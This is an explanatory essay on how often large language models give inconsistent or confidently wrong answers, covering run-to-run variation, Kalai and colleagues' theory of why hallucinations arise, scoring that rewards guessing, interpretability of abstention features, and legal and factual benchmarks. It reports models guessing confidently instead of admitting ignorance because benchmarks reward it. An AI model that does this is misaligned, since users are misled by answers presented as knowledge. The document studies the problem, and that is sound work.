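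A model's overall test score can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change, so someone choosing a product by its published accuracy may think it more consistent than it is. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* gave some older models the same 335 questions five times. GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% each time, but it changed its answer to between 21% and 33% of the questions from one attempt to the next.

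In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the actions of two small open-weight models in a simulated hospital record system, where the models could order tests and request medication. They ran each of 50 tasks five times. With the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, at temperature 0.7, 43 tasks led to an order in at least one run, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others, and in 28 it recorded a different value, dose or lab measurement. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked every run as a failure, so its scores did not show the differences.

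There is less evidence for programming. In their coding tests, Yuan and colleagues measured how the share of solved problems changed between hardware set-ups. This does not show how often a model would write a materially different program for the same request.

### Errors that recur every time

This variation is a reason to want repeatable output, but it involves only unstable errors, which appear in some runs and not in others. Making the output more repeatable does not remove stable errors, which appear in every run.

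*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, running each scenario three times. In the scenario that models failed most often, about a 59-year-old veteran, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mixed up two separate exemptions and wrongly found the applicant ineligible in all three runs. GPT-5-mini was right once and wrong twice, and GPT-5.4 was right every time. A caseworker who ran the question three times would have seen GPT-5-mini's answers differ and might have looked up the rule, but would have seen the same wrong answer each time from Claude Opus 4.6.

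A stable error can depend on the exact wording. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek took the same tests three times, and each model's answers agreed closely across runs. But DeepSeek was wrong all three times on an English question about how much fluid to use to flush a dose of epinephrine, so repeating the question in English would not have exposed the mistake. When the researchers asked it in Chinese, DeepSeek was right all three times.

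Users also can't count on rounding to expose a mistake at temperature zero. In the notice-period example, the score for "30 days" was 0.91 higher than the score for "60 days". In the near-tie between "know" and "have", the gap between the scores shifted by only about 0.13 between runs. A shift of that size wouldn't put "60 days" ahead, so the model would print "30 days" whether the server was busy or quiet, even if the contract provides for 60 days.

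Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran their tasks at temperature 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding, so their results show what happens to accuracy when the output becomes more repeatable.

| Model | Temperature | Tasks where orders differed between runs | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 10 of 20 | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 3 of 20 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 43 of 43 | 18% |
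| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 11 of 21 | 22% |

(The task counts leave out tasks in which the model never placed an order, while the pass rates cover all 50 tasks.)

Lowering the temperature made both models much more consistent but raised their pass rates by only 1 and 4 points. These are weak models, and the researchers warn against generalizing from the rates, but the legal study had a similar result. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to about a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, yet it matched the court's decision about as often, 52.9% of the time against 53.9%. Court decisions are a rough measure of correctness when the judges themselves disagreed, but nothing in the study suggests that the more consistent model was better at law. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an earlier test, ran mostly at temperature zero and still found that models hallucinated about the law.

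I think the evidence here is fairly one-sided.

Repeatable output has other uses, mainly finding out what went wrong. A developer who can reproduce a bad answer can change one instruction and see whether that fixes it. An auditor can confirm that a particular model and prompt produced a disputed letter, if someone kept both.

A team can't test one input and assume that similar inputs are safe. *Jagged Judges* also repeated its judgments with a different string of random characters in the model's instructions each time. The strings were irrelevant to the question, but verdicts from all five models listed, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, changed more often than when the input stayed the same. A contract with a different client's name is also a new input, so a successful test on last month's contract is limited evidence about this month's.

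Repeatability also removes a warning. At temperature 1, someone who asks the notice-period question twice will get two different answers about 54% of the time, which is a good reason to check the contract. With perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, the second answer will match the first even if it is wrong, so neither the user nor a checking tool that compares runs will see any disagreement.

### What users can still control

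Few users of the leading services can choose greedy decoding, because providers have largely withdrawn the temperature setting. OpenAI still offers the setting on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning off. Using it is a poor choice for difficult work, because the developer gets somewhat steadier output but loses the reasoning that gives the model a chance to catch its own mistakes.

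Some services let developers fix the random seed so that the draws are the same each time. Even with a fixed seed, Google promises only a "best effort" to return the same response. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude and other models, offers no seed in its main conversation interface, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026). In the paper's tests, which used Bedrock to find patients' identifying details in medical notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's output still varied slightly over five trials at temperature zero.

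An organization that needs exact repeatability can run an open-weight model on its own hardware. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that greedy decoding was exactly reproducible on their local set-up, so they tested at a temperature of 0.05 instead of zero. Running the model locally also lets the organization decide when to change it.

Users of hosted models often can't decide when the model changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest", which points to the Instant model that ChatGPT currently uses, on 24 June. OpenAI announced the change, but software that requested "chat-latest" would have switched to the new model without any change to its code. *Confidently Wrong* reports that several of its results for leading models failed to replicate six weeks later with the same prompts and test software.

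Default settings can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium reasoning effort unless the developer chooses otherwise, and Claude Fable 5.2 uses high. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a request that doesn't specify the effort level still succeeds after the switch to Fable 5.2, and the only signs of the change are different costs, response times and results.

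## Why partial knowledge comes out as a confident answer

No decoding setting can supply a fact that a model never learned. The model could still reply "I don't know", but it often gives a specific answer instead, largely because of how developers train and score models. The problem starts, though, with how models store facts.

### How much a model can hold

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information the parameters can hold. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount each model memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in the answer to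 one yes-or-no question.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits. That is about one bit, or one yes-or-no answer, for every 520 tokens (roughly 400 words). Recording a birthday takes nine bits, since eight can distinguish only 256 dates.

These figures are rough. The models in the random-string tests had at most 20 million parameters, 1/400 as many as the 8-billion-parameter model. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reported about 0.8 in a different set-up. By any of these estimates, the model's capacity is far below the size of its training text. Capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a larger model can store more facts but still not all of them.

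Models can work with limited storage because most text is predictable. Grammar and stock phrases recur, so a model can store a pattern once and reuse it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns. With enough training text, a model could still complete some passages word for word, but it did so about as often for passages outside its training text, so an exact completion is weak evidence that the model has stored the passage.

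A model can't work out a birthday or a docket number from a pattern. Storing one improves its predictions only when that fact comes up, so Einstein's birthday is worth storing but a town clerk's probably isn't. The model still learns what birthdays look like, because they all have the same form. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 preprint, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

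### Writing a true statement is harder than recognizing one

Limited storage doesn't explain why the model gave a date at all. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes models toward such answers even if the training text has no mistakes and includes plenty of examples of people saying "I don't know". Their proof compares writing with the easier task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid.

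Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 500 out of 1,000 people and has no information about the rest. An examiner shows it 1,000 true birthdays and 1,000 false ones chosen at random. The examiner counts a date as accepted if the model assigns it a probability above 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person.

The model accepts the 500 birthdays it has learned. For the other 500 people, it spreads its probability evenly, giving each date 1/365. That is just below the cut-off, so it rejects their true birthdays along with all the false ones. It misjudges 500 of the 2,000 statements, or 25%. If the examiner then asks it to state all 1,000 birthdays, it will get about 499 wrong, or about 50%.

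The error rate in writing is twice the error rate in judging, and Kalai and colleagues prove that it can never be much less than that:

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The factor of two arises because only half the statements in the judging test are true, so the model's failure to recognize true statements counts for half as much there.

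The first correction, $|V|/|E|$, allows for lucky guesses. It is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, it is about 1/364, which is negligible. For a true-or-false question, it is 1, and the formula guarantees nothing because a guess has an even chance of being right.

The second correction, $\delta$, measures a narrow kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output made up of statements to which it assigns a high probability and the share of the training text made up of those same statements. Pretraining keeps this difference small because, if making all those statements slightly more or less probable would improve the model's predictions, training would tend to make that change.

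A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because it gives that answer far more often than it appears in the training text. The theorem therefore allows a model that never errs, as long as the model departs from the statistics of its training text. Post-training can cause this. The preprint reprints charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

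According to OpenAI's preprint, writing one token at a time is not the basic cause of confident errors. A model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" does have to continue with some date, but the preprint's proof does not depend on the order in which a model writes. It applies equally to a system that produces whole documents at once, provided that training fits the system to the distribution of text.

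### Facts that appear only once

The proof leads to an estimate of how often a pretrained model will be wrong about facts that follow no pattern. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times. Most of the mentions are of famous people, but 200 are of people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues call such facts singletons, so the singleton rate in this example is 20%.

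That rate also estimates how often a birthday will be missing from the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If you delete one of the 1,000 mentions at random, the remaining 999 will lack that birthday only if the deleted mention was a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. The next birthday that comes up outside the training text is in much the same position as the deleted one, so there is about a 20% chance that the training text doesn't contain it. The model can only guess at a missing birthday, and it will be right one time in 365. If it answers these questions as readily as the others, it will be wrong on about 20% of birthday questions overall.

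The errors in this calculation concern people the text never mentioned, so a model could make these errors even if it had stored every singleton perfectly. Because storage is limited, it probably loses some singletons too, which would raise the error rate.

The exact theorem subtracts three corrections from the 20%: one for lucky guesses, one for sample size, and $\delta$. With a billion mentions and a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19%. With only a million mentions, it falls to about 8% because the correction for sample size is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as roughly the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

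The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- The facts are independent, so that one person's birthday says nothing about another's.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The training examples are questions with answers, in the same mix that users will ask.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic, and they expect more errors when it fails. It will often fail for professionals, who tend to look up things that few people have written about. The capitals of most countries, however, appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship, but the 20% is an illustration, not the error rate of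 an actual model.

### Why invented references need another explanation

Invented references have been one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination, although by this reasoning models should be good at references. Authors publicize their work, so a typical article appears on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other articles' reference lists. Few references should therefore be singletons.

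Kalai and colleagues suggest that the type of model may be at fault. A neural network that has processed a list of publications is a less reliable record of them than a database containing the same list. Their clearest example of a poor model is a kind that was common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model uses only the words "out of" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of". It has to treat the two sentences alike, so if both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it has trained on.

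Counting letters is a more recent case. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The researchers assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, R1 got the right answer because it used a better method.

The best remedy depends on this distinction. Training on more text about an obscure person might fix a wrong birthday. But if references go wrong because the network blurs together titles and authors that appear many times in its training text, connecting the model to a database of publications will help more than adding text.

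Some errors have other causes. A model can repeat a mistake from its training text or wrongly answer a question that resembles a familiar one, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. No amount of training will let it decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key.

### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Post-training corrects many of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It could in principle also teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores its models has kept this from fully happening.

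Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose the lawyer's question about the notice period were on such a test, and the model's answer of "30 days" had a 62% chance of being right. Answering would earn 0.62 points on average, and abstaining would earn nothing. Even "90 days", with a 13% chance, would score better on average than "I don't know". This holds for every question on such a test, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

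Nine of the ten influential tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One was SWE-bench, which has models fix real software problems and scores a wrong fix the same as an admission of uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, which uses a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user might get 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations might get 5 or 6.

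Scores on these tests can influence a model even if developers don't train directly on the tests, because developers use the scores to choose between training data, methods and versions. Measures that reduce errors can make a model look worse. For example, comparing two answers and abstaining when they disagree lowered accuracy for all four models the researchers tried it on.

The same scoring put o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini in OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer had cost a point, the newer model would have won easily, with −4 points per 100 questions against −51. (A model that answered nothing would beat both, with zero.)

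The argument shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination such scoring causes. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy on this test, so developers can resist the pressure from scoring to some extent.

### When an answer is worth the risk

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for errors. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold $t$, the right penalty for an error is $t/(1-t)$ points, with one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects to score:

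$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. In the notice-period example, a threshold of 75% makes the penalty 3 points. Without the contract, the model has a 62% chance of being right, so answering would score 0.62 − 0.38 × 3, or −0.52 points on average, and it should say "I don't know". With the contract attached, it has a 98% chance of being right, so answering would score 0.98 − 0.02 × 3, or 0.92 points on average, and it should answer.

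| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score at 62% confidence | Average score at 98% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.52 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.80 | 0.80 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT and some Indian entrance exams have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the penalty, as an exam paper does, so that the model can adjust how readily it guesses. Without this information, two models with the same knowledge can get different scores because one's tendency to guess happens to suit the scoring better.

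When the researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero on SimpleQA, so it would have done better by declining every question.

A professional can put the same kind of instruction in a prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The results suggest that the model will then abstain more often, but that the answers it does give may be right much less than 90% of the time.

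### When a name looks familiar

Researchers have also looked inside models for the point at which they either answer or abstain. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many patterns called features. Some features indicated whether the model recognized a person or a film as one it could recall facts about.

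Adjusting these features could make a model refuse questions about well-known entities, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found the features in the base model, before chat training, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Chat training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features is on by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which switch that group off and let the model answer. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the group stayed on and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer"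 features, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without anyone interfering. Claude sometimes recognizes a name but has nothing else stored about the person. The familiar name can still switch off the default, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. Lawyers have reason to be especially careful with an obscure lawsuit against a famous company, because it would similarly combine a familiar name with missing details.

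Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model. The mechanism also responds to things other than knowledge. In a 2025 update on Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes this research, Anthropic reports that having the model play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features on a question it could normally answer. A feature related to a problem's apparent difficulty also affected them. An "I don't know" therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the answer.

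A broader study suggests that signs of ignorance are often present inside a model but too weak to change its response. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model began its reply, the researchers compared its score for the likeliest first token of an answer with its score for the likeliest first token of an "I don't know". This comparison predicted whether the model would answer or abstain about 98% of the time.

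The scores were generally lower for unanswerable questions, as they should be, but on average they still favored an answer for 27% of those questions. The share ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. In one example, the answer token's logit was 3.25 higher than the abstention token's, which makes the answer token about 26 times as probable under the softmax formula at temperature 1.

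Nguyen and colleagues traced the lead to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components in the earlier layers pushed the model toward answering, and later components counteracted this, often too weakly. Strengthening the later components hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers, even when the researchers multiplied their output by 1,000. A small separate program worked better. It used the activity of all these components to determine whether the model should answer, and was right 12 percentage points more often than the model itself. Users of a hosted model can't install such a program, because it needs access to the model's internal activity.

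Not every model abstains by default. Contrary to the earlier results, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models attempted an answer unless something triggered a refusal. A search through 32,768 features found one that writes the first token of a refusal but no equivalent for invented answers, only features related to the topic, phrasing and format of an attempt. In such a model, an invented answer comes from the ordinary answering process with a fact missing, and there may be no internal warning signal to detect.

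The paper suggests that post-training determines which default a model has. That would fit the results of *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which asked a panel of models about people of varying prominence. Some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography. A user who relies on one model to decline when it knows too little can't assume that another model will decline in the same cases.

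### Whether hallucination is inevitable

If training can change the default, the theorems that hallucination is inevitable need a closer look. Xu and colleagues adapted an argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They start with a list of models and a list of questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once.

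A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to each question now differs from the answers of all models up to that question's number, so the answer to question 100 differs from those of models 1 through 100. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and model 100 is wrong on every question from the hundredth onward. The same construction works against any single model.

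The proof by Xu and colleagues constructs a hypothetical world in which the correct answers are defined to differ from the models' answers. It gives no reason to think that questions about contracts or statutes work that way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, which surely include finding a notice period in a contract. The practical problems they identify require more computing steps than a model can perform, such as listing every possible string of a given length when the length is large. They also state that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult an outside source such as a database.

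*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem. But it also proves that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The two results are compatible because a model could be wrong on every question longer than a million words, of which there are infinitely many, without any user ever noticing.

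The reassuring result holds only if the training data is good enough and plentiful enough, and the paper explicitly sets aside the case in which that data differs from the real world. In practice, developers have finite data with facts missing, which is the case Kalai and colleagues' singleton argument covers. The positive theorem therefore removes a supposed barrier in principle, but it doesn't establish how much data would be enough for, say, every reported court decision.

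OpenAI's preprint replies more simply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and having the system say "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but add that a model that answers any question beyond its training data will be wrong in some possible world.

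OpenAI's system is safe because it answers so little. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. In some areas of mathematics, such a system can't answer every question that has an answer. For example, if a formal theory is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes. A program that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory does settle.

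As Imamura points out, this limit follows from results that logicians established decades ago. It doesn't apply everywhere. For example, there is a method that settles every question in arithmetic with addition alone. The theorem also doesn't predict how often a real model will hallucinate, or how often it would have to abstain in legal or medical work.

Kalai and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-mini give a rough idea of how much guessing increases errors in practice. By default, the model abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When the researchers told it to make its best guess because errors carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5%, answered 21.8% correctly and got 76.7% wrong. Guessing therefore added about 6 right answers and about 56 wrong ones per 100 questions.

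Most lawyers would accept that trade, though the ratio comes from one small model on a test of obscure facts. Even at the default setting, more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong. To avoid the remaining errors by abstention alone, it would have to decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

Users may not welcome a model that admits it doesn't know. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many people preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. A developer who trains a model to abstain more often could therefore lose customers, in addition to getting lower scores on the standard tests.

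## How often current models are wrong, and how often they admit not knowing

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that, unlike most, penalizes guessing. The company counts wrong answers and abstentions separately and adds new models as they come out. Its public ranking is probably the best place to look up how often a current model is confidently wrong about facts.

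### What AA-Omniscience measures

The test covers 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that an AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped or rewrote ambiguous ones. Each question has one short, exact answer. One asks which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

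The questions are closed-book, so the model can't search the web or open documents. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then puts each reply into one of four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

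Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from the numbers of correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstaining ($a$) replies. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The other two are:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions count as zero.

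The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer. Users will usually care more about the share of its definite answers that are wrong, $i/(c+i)$.

Neither figure is the error rate to expect in everyday work, because the researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. A lawyer should see fewer errors than in the test when asking about a famous case, but might see more when asking about an obscure local rule.

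### Two models on 100 questions

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67), according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the model answered about 12 of every 100 questions wrong and declined or only partially answered another 9.

Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%. But only 12 of its 91 definite answers, or about 13%, were wrong.

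Gemini 4 Argon answers about 48 of every 100 questions correctly, gets about 2 wrong, and declines or partially answers the other 50. The wrong answers are about 4% of the 52 questions it doesn't answer correctly. This percentage is its hallucination rate, which is close to the lowest of any model on the leaderboard.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 48 |
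| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Declined or partial | 9 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Share of definite answers that are wrong | 13% | 4% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 67 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 43 | 42 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | −29 | 30 |

Fable 5.2 gives about six times as many wrong answers per question as Gemini 4 Argon, and its definite answers are about three times as likely to be wrong, but it also gives 31 more right answers. Its hallucination rate is about 14 times as high, which exaggerates the difference in reliability.

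The official net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which is too lenient for most professional work. The two models score the same when a wrong answer loses about three points, the penalty at which a model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. With heavier penalties, Gemini 4 Argon is the better choice. The last two rows are rough because both models answered under the same general instruction to be careful, and they might have abstained more if the instructions had stated a heavier penalty.

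Fable 5.2 suits jobs in which someone will check every answer anyway. A researcher looking for a half-remembered case gets 79 good leads out of 100, and the 12 bad ones take a few minutes each to rule out. Gemini 4 Argon suits jobs in which nobody will check each answer, such as filling in thousands of database fields. Half the fields would stay empty, but few would be wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest pairing models that know less but abstain well with search tools, because an "I don't know" can trigger a search.

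A low hallucination rate means little by itself. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the December board, 8%, but its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't store many facts, so it presumably gets its low rate by declining many questions. On the original version of the test, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

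The settings matter less than the choice of model. At high effort, the default for developers, Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 77% and a net score of 64, which means 13 wrong answers per 100 instead of 12.

### How fast the scores have moved

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score on the first version of the test, at 4.8. Only two other models scored above zero. GPT-5, at high effort, tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. More than half of its definite answers were wrong, even though it was instructed to answer only when confident.

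Within weeks, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40, seven points more than the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Most of Fable 5's lead came from higher accuracy. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was slightly more accurate but also guessed more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4%, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6%. Its accuracy was the highest ever measured on the test, but the increase in guessing cancelled out the gain, so its net score stayed level.

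Version 1.1 of the question set, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and 600 that it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones.

The scores of 4.8 in November 2025 and 67 in December 2026 come from different question sets, so the difference between them doesn't give the exact size of the improvement. But most models score lower on the new set than on the old one, so easier questions can't explain the rise. The improvement over those 13 months is real and very large.

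Google has also overtaken Anthropic. In November 2025, Anthropic had the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, led by Claude 4.5 Haiku at 26%, and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high. By December 2026, Google had the two lowest rates, and Fable 5.2's rate was somewhat higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's 48% on the older questions. A firm that chose a model in 2025 because it often admitted not knowing should check whether the current version still does.

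I think these results support the view that developers can train confident errors away. Gemini 4 Argon, a leading model, almost never guesses. But it leaves half the questions without a full answer, and the published figures don't show how many of those it would have got right if it had tried. Fable 5.2 reached the top of the ranking even though it still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer.

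Firms can run a version of this test themselves, because Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions. When version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so the public questions are a fair sample of the full set. They will become less useful if developers start training on them.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

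AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall. Summarization tests measure how faithful a summary is to a supplied text by counting the statements the text doesn't support. The model needs no stored facts for this, so it can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

Software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation should include only what the patient and doctor said. A model's score on closed-book questions, which it answers from memory, does not predict how often it will add something to the note, such as a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned.

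Tests that supply documents also disagree with one another, because their graders look for different things. Three of the tests described in Artificial Analysis' methodology show how much this can matter:

- In GDP.pdf, models work from long professional documents. The grading model sees the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but never the document. It has no way to notice an invented statement that none of the criteria mention.
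- In MLCR-AA, models answer questions about long medical records. An answer has to be complete, and no claim in it may contradict the record. On that wording, an invented symptom could get through if the record is silent about it.
- In the current version of Harvey's legal benchmark, the graders compare the whole piece of work with the source documents and look specifically for hallucinations.

The same text could pass the first of these and fail the last, so before relying on a published "hallucination rate", a buyer should find out what information the grader and the model each had.

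### Errors in legal work

Short questions are also much simpler than the work professionals give to models. In May 2026, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, released a benchmark that is closer to real assignments. Each task has an instruction, a set of materials from a client matter and a document to produce (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*).

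LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* retells a fictional example involving the purchase of a software company for $458 million. The model has to read eight major contracts and several other documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memorandum for the deal team and the board. Graders check the memorandum against 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, and it passes only if it meets all of them.

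Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also gives a task a score of zero if it finds a single material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The rule is based on Harvey's studies with legal professionals, which found that hallucinations strongly affected which documents lawyers preferred. The benchmark has 120 tasks in 24 areas of practice, and three models from different developers do the grading.

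| Model (highest effort setting) | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

(The final score is the average share of graders who found that a task met every criterion, counting tasks with a material hallucination as zero.)

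Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15, but it also averaged the most material hallucinations, at more than one and a half per task. A partner who checked its memorandum against a list of required points would be satisfied and would probably send it out with a serious error in it.

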